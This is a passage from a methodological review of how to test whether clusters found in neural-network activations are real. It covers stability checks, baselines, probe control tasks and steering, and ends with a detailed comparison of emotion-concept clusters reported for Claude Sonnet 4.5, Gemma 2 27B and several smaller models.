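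The clusters are stable because the cloud of points is long, and splitting it across the middle is clearly better than splitting it in two any other way. In a round cloud, every line through the centre is an equally good border, so independent samples would give borders at unrelated angles, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.62. Neither cloud contains real clusters, so the difference between 0.99 for the long cloud and 0.62 for the round one reflects only their shapes. Activations that vary mainly in one direction, for example with sentence length, resemble the long cloud.

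Suppose k-means always found the solution with the lowest φ, the sum of squared distances to the centroids. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains that if only one solution had that φ, the algorithm would return almost the same clusters from any large sample, even if k were wrong. In one example, two of three groups lie close together, and with k = 2 the algorithm merges those two every time.

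Von Luxburg shows that it can be useful for the ordinary k-means algorithm to get stuck in a local optimum. Suppose the data have two well-separated groups, k is 3, and each group contains at least one starting centroid. The third centroid usually stays in the group where it started, so about half of the runs split one group and half split the other. This instability is a sign that k is too large. Restarts can hide it, because they bring the algorithm closer to an ideal version that always finds the best clustering. Comparing single runs is therefore useful even if the final clustering uses restarts.

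Failing a stability check is more informative than passing one. Unstable borders tend to run through dense regions, where a small shift moves many items. Stable borders often run through sparse regions, but not always, as the line shows. If the line had a wide gap in the middle, no items would change sides, but a cut-off of 0.85 is too low to distinguish the two cases. Von Luxburg notes that instability tends to grow with k even when the data has no clusters, so a researcher has to compare each score with the score for unclustered data at the same k.

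John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, found that a widely used form of consensus clustering favoured high values of k and produced many false positives in studies that sort patients by their genetic data. To correct this, their version adds a comparison with reference data that has no clusters.

### Untrained networks and surface features

A stable cluster, even one with a real gap around it, may come from the input rather than from anything the network learned. One way to check is to run the same inputs through an untrained network, with the same architecture but random weights, and cluster its activations the same way. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors, and similar inputs into similar ones. As the warning in Elman's footnote implies, these vectors can also carry traces of the preceding words. If the trained network's clusters match parts of speech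 with an ARI of 0.30 and the untrained network's with 0.25, most of the agreement did not require training. The researcher should repeat this with several sets of random weights, since one set may score unusually high or low.

For language models, another baseline is the static token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model stores for each token before any layer has processed the context. If the names of the months already form a cluster there, finding the same cluster in layer 12 does not show that the layers in between created it. Cases where the same token has different functions are more informative.

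Gordon and colleagues report such cases among their 510 clusters of estimated responses in Pythia-14M. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks used to format text, while the letters h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. Static embeddings could not separate the asterisks, because an asterisk always has the same embedding. But the neighbouring tokens might explain both results, because an asterisk after a number is usually a multiplication sign and the five letters all follow the same symbol. Chater and Conkey found the same problem with Elman's tree, so a baseline for tokens in context should include the tokens around them.

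Text length, position, word frequency or capital letters may explain the clusters more simply. A researcher can test this by training a classifier to predict each item's activation cluster from these surface features. If it is right for 90 per cent of new items, the clusters contain little beyond those features. This is a better test than clustering the features themselves and comparing the result with the activation clusters, because k-means might cut the same continuum in different places. A researcher can also hold a feature constant, for example by checking whether texts of exactly 20 tokens still fall into groups that match the proposed category.

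A cluster that matches a baseline may still matter to the network, because the network can use length or position. The match only removes the reason to describe the cluster as a category of grammar or meaning.

### Other models, layers and corpora

If a cluster also appears in another network, it is unlikely to be an accident of one network's training. Gordon and colleagues tested the clusters from Pythia-14M in larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They calculated each cluster's conductance, which is the share of its links that lead outside the set. In every model the conductance was well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. They conclude that the clusters are not artefacts of the small model.

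The results support this conclusion, but random sets are a weak baseline, since any collection of similar contexts, such as all the tokens that follow one symbol, would probably also score well below 1. The models also come from one family and were trained on the same texts, so they may agree because the texts contain the pattern. Gordon and colleagues themselves describe the clusters as reflecting structure in the data that larger models also learn to respond to.

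They also clustered the larger models from scratch and found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. They suggest that the measurements may be noisier in larger models, or that these models respond to more patterns at once. Checking that old clusters stay together is a weaker test than finding them again, because a cluster's items can remain near one another even if the algorithm would now draw the borders elsewhere. A direct test would match the new clusters to the old ones and report the Jaccard index for each match.

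Finding a cluster again in the next layer is weaker evidence than finding it in another model. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so neighbouring layers have very similar vectors. A new corpus is a harder test. The researcher can assign the new items to the old centroids, cluster the new corpus separately and compare the two partitions, as when calculating prediction strength. If a cluster found in news text does not return in fiction, it may depend on the topics or format of news, or the fiction may contain too few examples of the category.

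### Labels and control tasks

*Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (2021) uses the term *external validation* for comparing clusters with variables that were not used to form them. Independent labels are better evidence than names chosen after reading the clusters. However, a cluster can match a label because both depend on something else. In Kroeger and Bindschaedler's cat and dog experiment, the groups matched the animals with an overall purity of 0.96. Randomising the patch colours lowered the purity to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the groups had followed the colour. To tell which of two labels a cluster follows, a researcher needs items that the two labels would group differently.

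Linear probes also use outside labels, but they can succeed where no cluster exists. Suppose two categories each form a bell-shaped cloud in 400 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and their averages differ by 0.1 in each coordinate. The distance between the averages is 0.1 × √400 = 2. The best linear probe combines the small differences and labels 84 per cent of new items correctly. But the two clouds merge into one with a single peak, even along the line between their averages. Two items are typically 28.28 apart if they share a category and 28.35 apart if they don't, so the silhouette is below 0.01.

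A probe can also learn things that say little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then calculated

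selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. Even the linear probe learned 71.2 per cent of the random tags. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do well because individual words are easier to identify there.

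Later papers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so it differs from the real task in more than the meaning of the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control tasks rely on the assumption that activations contain no information about random tags. But activations that identify a word also determine its tag if the tag depends only on the word.

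*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still uses selectivity and interprets a high value as a sign that the activations encode the property. That is reasonable if the control task removes the most likely shortcut, which is not always the identity of the word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut was position. The probes predicted whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed, and vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often. One control therefore shuffled the success labels only among vectors from the same position, which kept the effect of position but removed any other link between vectors and labels. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average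 of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same shuffling would work for clusters, because it shows how much agreement with a label remains after accounting for position.

### Steps across a border and inside a cluster

None of the checks so far shows that the network uses a cluster. For that, a researcher has to change the activations. If a and b are the centroids of two clusters, steering moves an activation vector x along the line between them:

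x′ = x + α(b − a)

A change in the output shows that this direction matters, but it does not show that the border does. Suppose the activations lie along a line from 0 to 1, and k-means has cut it at 0.5. If the output changes in proportion to position, a step of 0.2 has the same effect everywhere. If the network treats the two halves as categories, a step from 0.4 to 0.6 will have a large effect and a step from 0.1 to 0.3 almost none. The test is therefore

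border effect = average change for steps across the border − average change for equal steps inside a cluster

The steps must match in direction as well as length, because networks can be much more sensitive to some directions than others. It also helps to measure the probabilities of different outputs and not just the most likely output, which can switch suddenly even when the probabilities change smoothly.

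A positive border effect does not show that the border is in exactly the right place. If the network switches at 0.45, three-quarters of the upward steps of 0.2 that cross 0.5 will also cross 0.45. Moving along the line in small steps and recording where the output changes most would locate the network's own border, if it has one.

Moving an activation a long way can also produce a vector unlike any the network normally has, and the output may then change because the computation breaks down. Replacing one item's activation with another's avoids this, because the new vector did occur in the network. The test compares replacements within a cluster with replacements across clusters, using pairs that are equally far apart. But the replacement also brings in the other item's topic, wording and position, so the pairs should match on these as far as possible. If neither moving nor replacing the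 activation has an effect, the network may still use the distinction, since later layers might get it from another token.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 intervene on clusters, but few appear to compare steps of equal size within a cluster and across its border. Much of the work has a practical aim. *IDEEA* (2026) runs k-means separately on positive and negative examples of a concept, pairs the clusters and steers along the differences between their centroids. Having several directions lets the method adapt to each input, which may help even if the clusters are arbitrary pieces of a continuum. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) pushes a language model's activations towards one cluster centre or away from another. One of its rules intervenes only when the model is close to entering a cluster it should avoid. Because the border determines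 when this rule applies, better behaviour could come from good timing even if the border has no special significance within the model.

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) has a more useful control for comparing groupings. The paper clusters possible continuations of a text, steers the model towards each cluster and measures whether its preference shifts to the continuations in that cluster. The control repeats this with the same number of k-means clusters based on meaning alone. If steering works equally well with both groupings, the information about the model's internal mechanisms used in the original clusters has added nothing.

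Averages for each cluster also need a baseline. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports mean scores of 0.079, 0.080, 0.065 and 0.067 for how strongly features from four clusters affected a driving system's plans. A random division of the features into four groups might produce averages just as close, so these scores alone are weak evidence that the clusters have different functions. The clusters differed more in their secondary effects, such as how widely the proposed plans spread out.

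*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for clusters of sparse-autoencoder features whose activity forms a simplex, a shape such as a triangle, with a distinct meaning at each corner. The researchers steered a language model from one corner to another and scored how often a classifier recognised the intended result in the model's text. All eight real clusters that qualified for the test had positive scores, and without controls all eight would have looked like successes. But the null clusters used as controls scored between 0.150 and 0.358, overlapping with most of the real ones. Only one real cluster combined a positive score, 0.419, with a significant result on a separate test of the geometry. For the other seven, the researchers do not treat steering as confirmation on its own.

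The clearest control comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), which studies small recurrent networks trained to imitate a process that switches at random between hidden states. The activations occupied two regions, and a few "kick neurons" moved the network from one to the other. Suppressing these neurons, or the noise that drives them, stopped the switching, while changing neurons outside the groups that supply this noise did not. The researchers used the same starting points and random input in each condition, so the difference must come from the intervention. This is good evidence that the two regions are distinct states of the network, though it does not show exactly where the boundary between them lies.

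## The emotion clusters in language models: one finding under several methods

Several recent studies have clustered emotions in the activations of language models. Between them, they used k-means, hierarchical clustering and human judgement on different networks and kinds of item. Comparing them shows how much of one published clustering stays the same when the seed, network, items or algorithm changes.

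### From 171 words to ten families

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, twelve on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through signs such as shaking hands or a racing heart.

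They then ran the stories through the model and recorded the activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions to get one concept vector per word. To reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion, they also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the principal components that explain half of the variance in those activations, and removed those directions from the 171 vectors.

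Sofroniew and colleagues tried k-means with several values of k and presented the result for k = 10, which gave interpretable groups. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name the groups. They used hierarchical clustering only to sort the rows of a heat map of cosine similarities, and UMAP only to plot the clusters.

People's choices therefore affected almost every step. The word list determined which families could appear and how large they would be. It contains "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified", but few words for amusement. Since k-means counts each word once, an emotion with many near-synonyms has more influence over the centroids, just as a common category does when tokens are clustered. The largest family, "Fear and Overwhelm", has 41 words, and the smallest, "Playful Amusement", has two.

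The researchers chose k by judging whether the groups made sense, but eight or twelve groups would probably have made sense to them too. The names also fit some members badly. "Competitive Pride" covers "proud" and "triumphant" but also "spiteful", "vengeful" and "vindictive", and "Fear and Overwhelm" includes "amazed" and "awestruck". The same model wrote the stories, supplied the activations and named the groups, so none of these steps is an independent check on the others.

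Sofroniew and colleagues treat the clusters as a sanity check on the vectors. They call the geometry unsurprising and expect that a simple embedding model might give a similar structure if applied to the stories or even to the emotion words.

### The same words in Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that was not trained as an assistant. The original stories were not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompts. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. Hollowell kept the same word list, averaging, removal of neutral directions and k = 10, and did not tune these choices to make the two models agree.

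Both studies published the full membership of their ten clusters, so we can count how many members of each Claude family fall into each Gemma family. The table shortens the names of Gemma's families.

| Family in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Words | Families of the same words in Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | joy 20 |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | serenity 9 |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | warmth 7, serenity 7, low mood 1 |
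| Competitive Pride | 9 | contempt 6, joy 2, warmth 1 |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | joy 2 |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | low mood 10, lethargy 4, fear 1 |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | contempt 2, fear 1 |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | anger 17, contempt 7, guilt 1 |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | fear 27, astonishment 11, guilt 3 |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | low mood 21, guilt 10, astonishment 1 |

The ARI between these two partitions is 0.547. The joy, anger and fear families appear clearly in both. All 20 of Claude's joy words share a cluster in Gemma with only four others, which gives a Jaccard index of 20/24, or 0.83. The index is 0.68 for anger, 0.63 for fear, and lower for the rest.

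Most of the disagreement comes from whole groups of words rather than individual words. Claude's partition keeps together 934 pairs of words that Gemma's separates. Two-thirds of these pairs come from three splits in Gemma's partition, which separate surprise from fear, guilt from despair, and contempt from anger. With k fixed at 10, giving surprise its own cluster means merging other clusters. In Claude, k-means used two of its ten clusters for groups of two and three words, and left surprise in the same cluster as fear.

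Which of these groups k-means merges depends on the random seed as well as the activations. Hollowell ran k-means on the same Gemma vectors with 50 seeds, and the mean ARI between runs was 0.686, with a minimum of 0.467. The partition in the table comes from one seed, and its average agreement with the other runs was 0.622, lower than for most seeds. Across all 50 seeds, the average agreement with Claude's families was 0.660.

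That last figure is almost as high as the agreement between two runs on Gemma alone, so changing the network, its developer, its training and the stories altered the partition only slightly more than changing the seed did. This is good evidence that the two models arrange the emotions similarly, and that the ten families are only one of many ways to divide that arrangement. If Claude's families are as sensitive to the seed as Gemma's, 0.660 is close to the best agreement anyone could expect.

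More restarts may not help. Hollowell's published partition is already the best of ten starts. If the other seeds also had ten starts each, several quite different partitions must have almost the same φ, the sum of squared distances that k-means minimises. Choosing the partition with the lowest φ would then give a repeatable answer but no reason to prefer its cluster boundaries.

### Emotions near a border

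The words that changed clusters most often between seeds were "infatuated", "paranoid", "mortified", "embarrassed", "restless" and "bored". "Infatuated" is the extreme case, with a vector whose cosine similarity is 0.548 with "aroused" and at most 0.28 with any other word. In the published Gemma partition it is in the astonishment family with "aroused", while in Claude it shares a family with "lonely" and "heartbroken". K-means assigns every word to a cluster, even a word like "infatuated" that doesn't clearly belong to any of them.

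Words with unstable assignments within Gemma also tend to be grouped differently across models. Five of the six least stable words (all but "bored") fell outside the largest group in their row of the table, compared with 50 of all 171 words. A researcher with only one model can therefore use repeated seeds to get some idea of which assignments will not carry over to another.

Hollowell also measured how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own family. The average was 76 per cent. Anger scored highest at 95 per cent and fear reached about 89, but warmth scored only 58, astonishment 45 and lethargy 28. Small families can't score well on this measure. Lethargy has four words, so each can have at most three neighbours from its own family, a maximum of 30 per cent. Hollowell points this out for lethargy, but it also affects warmth, which has eight words and a maximum of 70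 per cent. Hollowell describes the warm emotions as a boundary zone, but most of their shortfall may come from the size of the family. Astonishment has twelve words and could have scored 100 per cent, so its low score does show that the family is loose.

### Nearest neighbours and the vocabulary of the stories

Hollowell treats the nearest neighbours as firmer evidence than the families because they don't depend on k or a seed. The closest vector to "afraid" is "scared", with a cosine similarity of 0.987, followed by "frightened" at 0.983 and "terrified" at 0.933. "Joyful" is closest to "happy" (0.977), and "compassionate" to "empathetic" (0.965). These are near-synonyms, so the result shows that words with almost the same meaning get almost the same vector, but it doesn't establish where the boundary between fear and surprise lies.

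*Gemotions*, a less formal replication published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found the same main groups. It used a newer Google model, Gemma 4 31B, with stories written by Google's Gemini, and hierarchical clustering to produce 15 groups. The largest were joy with 35 words, fear with 28 and anger with 21, the same three emotions whose families matched best between Claude and Gemma 2. Surprise formed a group of 11 and nostalgia one of three. The broad emotion groups therefore appear even without k-means or stories written by Claude. But the network, the model that wrote the stories, the number of groups and the algorithm all differ from Hollowell's, so the differences in detail can't be attributed to any one of them.

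The families could come from the network's processing or from the words in the stories. Hollowell tested this with Gemma's static token embeddings, without running any of the model's layers. For each story, Hollowell averaged the embeddings of the tokens from the 50th onwards, then built 171 emotion vectors as before. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.960.

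K-means on Gemma's static token embeddings, which carry no context, gave ten families that had an ARI of 0.481 with the published partition from layer 31. Hollowell compares this with 0.467, the lowest agreement between any two seeds. It is more direct to compare it with other scores against the same published partition, which average 0.622 for other seeds on layer 31 and reach 0.547 for Claude's families. The token embeddings thus come nearly as close to Gemma's layer 31 families as Claude's activations do.

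Part of the agreement between Claude and Gemma may therefore come from the stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both sets from the same prompts, and it probably used similar details for the same emotion, such as trembling hands for fear. Banning the emotion words does not prevent this. Sofroniew and colleagues were right about simple embeddings, at least for this model.

Gemma learned its token embeddings in training, so they already place "panic" near "dread". The baseline therefore shows that the layers did not have to create most of the families, but it does not show that the network contributed nothing. Replacing each token's embedding with a random vector would remove what Gemma had learned and leave only which words the stories use. Any families that still appeared would come from the words in the stories.

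Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). The emotion vectors match human ratings of both more closely in layer 31 than in the static embeddings. In layer 31, the main direction of variation among the vectors has a correlation of 0.72 with valence, compared with 0.48 in the embeddings. The second direction has a correlation of 0.67 with arousal, compared with 0.18. Hollowell nevertheless does not count arousal as replicated, because it lines up with the second direction only in the later layers and only when all 171 words are included.

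### Reddit comments in seven models

The emotion vectors are averages over stories written to express one emotion. Iyer and colleagues instead clustered their 36,308 Reddit comments individually, and none of these were written for the study. They represented each comment by the vector at the final position of a prompt to name its emotion, using seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with about 1 to 9 billion parameters.

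Iyer and colleagues ran k-means with every k from 2 to 35, and in all seven models the silhouette score was highest at k = 2. The two clusters roughly separate positive from negative comments. When they matched one cluster to each, the balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of positive and negative comments placed in the correct cluster) was between 78 and 84 per cent. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not follow the division neatly.

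The silhouette peak at two clusters is good evidence that valence is the dominant difference, but not that the emotions form two groups, because the score is undefined for a single cluster and a continuum from negative to positive would also produce a peak at two. The emotion vectors give mixed evidence of a gap between groups. Hollowell observes that the most positive of 45 emotions lie apart from the others in a plot from Sofroniew and colleagues, while in Gemma the positive emotions form a dense, graded cloud. This was judged by eye from a figure, and nobody appears to have tested the gap against a null model.

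With more clusters, finer emotions begin to separate, but only weakly. The highest AMI with the 28 labels was between 0.171 and 0.213, depending on the model. K-means needed 13 to 17 clusters to come within 5 per cent of that maximum. For seven broad families, in which "fear" includes nervousness and "sadness" includes grief, it needed only three to six.

Iyer and colleagues then asked which labels share clusters. With k = 28, they calculated the probability that two comments fall into the same cluster:

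| Pair of comments | Probability of sharing a cluster |
|---|---|
| Same label | 0.140–0.176 |
| Different labels, same family | 0.050–0.060 |
| Different families | 0.027–0.031 |

If comments fell at random into 28 clusters of equal size, all three probabilities would be 1/28, or 0.036. Related emotions share clusters about twice as often as unrelated ones, and the difference was significant in every model when Iyer and colleagues compared it with random assignments of labels to families. But two comments with the same label are in different clusters more than four times out of five.

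Averaging may explain much of the contrast with the neat families in Claude. Suppose that along some direction, stories about two emotions differ by 2 on average, while stories about the same emotion vary with a standard deviation of 10. If the stories vary independently, an average over 1,200 of them has a standard deviation of only 10/√1,200, or about 0.29, so the two concept vectors are clearly distinct. But someone guessing which of the two emotions a single story is about from its position along that direction would be right only 54 per cent of the time. Well-separated concept vectors can come from stories that overlap almost completely. The two studies also differ in their models and texts, so averaging may not be the whole explanation.

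The comments support this account without relying on a clustering algorithm. When Iyer and colleagues averaged the vectors for each label, they found that in all seven models, the averages for labels in the same family pointed in more similar directions than those for labels in different families.

Linear probes recovered much more about the fine labels than k-means did. Iyer and colleagues report macro F1, which averages the following score over all labels, so that rare emotions count as much as common ones:

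F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of comments the probe assigns to a label that actually have that label, and R is the share of comments with that label that the probe finds. For the 28 labels, the macro F1 was between 0.360 and 0.404. Guessing labels at random, in proportion to how common they are, would score about 0.036. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about fine emotions that do not form separate clusters. But one probe for all 28 labels can score well by distinguishing dissimilar emotions, such as fear and joy, so its score does not show that it can distinguish similar ones, such as fear and nervousness.

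### Separating the algorithm from the distance and the sample

Iyer and colleagues found that emotions from the same family shared a cluster more often than emotions from different families in every k-means setting they tried, including nearby layers, the final layer, five values of k from 7 to 35 and three seeds. This difference in probability, called the family gap, was significant in every setting. The ranking of emotion pairs by how often they shared a cluster also stayed similar, with median correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between the main analysis and other settings.

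Average linkage gave much less consistent results. Depending on the model, the family gap was positive in 35 to 93 per cent of the settings and significant in 10 to 80 per cent. The median correlation with the original ranking of pairs was between 0.03 and 0.69. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the families are partly an artefact of k-means.

However, Iyer and colleagues had also switched to cosine distance and kept at most 100 comments per label, so they do not blame the algorithm. Four labels have fewer than 100 comments, so the smaller sample holds at most 2,663 comments. Neutral comments made up 35 per cent of the full data but about 4 per cent of this sample. K-means might also have given erratic results on the smaller sample.

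The change of distance is the least likely cause. Because these vectors have unit length, the change only halves the squared distances that k-means uses, and average linkage would make the same merges with either distance. Only unsquared Euclidean distance could give a different tree.

The following runs would separate the possible causes, provided they all use the same vectors, layers and numbers of clusters.

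| Run | Algorithm | Distance | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k-means | squared Euclidean | all 36,308 |
| 2 | k-means | squared Euclidean | 2,663 drawn at random |
| 3 | k-means | squared Euclidean | 2,663, at most 100 per label |
| 4 | average linkage | cosine | same as run 3 |
| 5 | average linkage | plain Euclidean | same as run 3 |
| 6 | average linkage | cosine | all 36,308 |

The published comparison is between runs 1 and 4. Runs 1 and 2 differ only in the number of comments, runs 2 and 3 only in the balance of labels, runs 3 and 4 only in the algorithm, and runs 4 and 5 only in the distance. Run 6 tests whether the algorithm has the same effect on the full data. This run is feasible because 36,308 comments would need about 13 gigabytes of memory at the rate Dalvi and colleagues gave for BERT.

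A researcher who could add only one run should add run 3. If the family gap stayed positive and significant in that run, the sample would be ruled out as the main cause of the difference, leaving the algorithm as the explanation. If the gap became as erratic as it was under average linkage, the sample would explain most of the difference.

The results of each run should include the cluster sizes. Average linkage can leave outliers unmerged until late in the tree, so a cut into 28 clusters might give one cluster of 2,636 comments and 27 single comments. Any two comments would then share a cluster with a probability of about 0.98, whatever their labels, and the family gap would depend on which 27 comments happened to stand alone. Such an unstable gap would reflect where the researcher cut the tree more than it reflected emotions. Adding a run with Ward linkage, which tends to give clusters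 of more even size, would help show whether the problem lies with trees in general or with average linkage.

Comparing the ARI between runs 3 and 4 with the baseline ARI between k-means seeds on that sample would show whether the two algorithms group the same comments together.

A similar test on the 171 emotion words would take seconds. Hollowell has released Gemma's vectors and used average linkage, but only to order the heat map for display. Someone could cut that tree into ten groups and compare them with the k-means families. An average ARI near 0.69 would mean that changing the algorithm matters no more than changing the seed. The vectors would first need scaling to length 1, because they tend to be longer for positive emotions (a correlation of 0.41 with the valence direction).

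### Steering with single emotions

None of these clusterings tests whether a network uses the families. Sofroniew and colleagues did intervene on Claude, but with vectors for single emotions rather than families. They wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from explaining scientific concepts to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between the activities in each pair. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score, the type of rating used in chess, for each activity. The scores ranged from 521 to 2,885.

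They then added an emotion vector to the activations at the words describing half of the activities, left the other half unchanged, and repeated the choices. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions tested, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how closely the emotion's vector had tracked the model's preferences before steering.

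The steering results are strong evidence that the individual vectors can affect what the model chooses. They do not support the ten families, because the experiment did not use the k-means clusters. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the vectors before clustering them, so setting k to 5, or moving "infatuated" to another family, would not change any steering result.

The more positive a language model rated an emotion, the more strongly that emotion's vector tended to track the preferences (a correlation of 0.76). A single scale from negative to positive could therefore account for much of the effect, without many distinct emotions.

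In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about its own feelings and measured how steering changed the probability of twelve emotion words. Steering with "loving" raised the probability of "happy", "proud" and "inspired", which belong to three different families. Steering with "desperate" raised the probability of "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous", of which only "guilty" is in the same family as "desperate". The effects evidently spread to related emotions both within and outside a family, but twelve words are too few to show whether they spread less easily between families than within one.

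To test whether the families matter, a researcher could choose pairs of emotion vectors with the same cosine similarity, half with both vectors in one family and half with vectors from two neighbouring families. The researcher would steer the model with each vector, record how the probabilities of many emotion words change, and compare the changes within each pair. If the effects are no more similar for pairs within a family than for pairs across families, the families explain nothing about the effects beyond what the distances between the vectors already explain.
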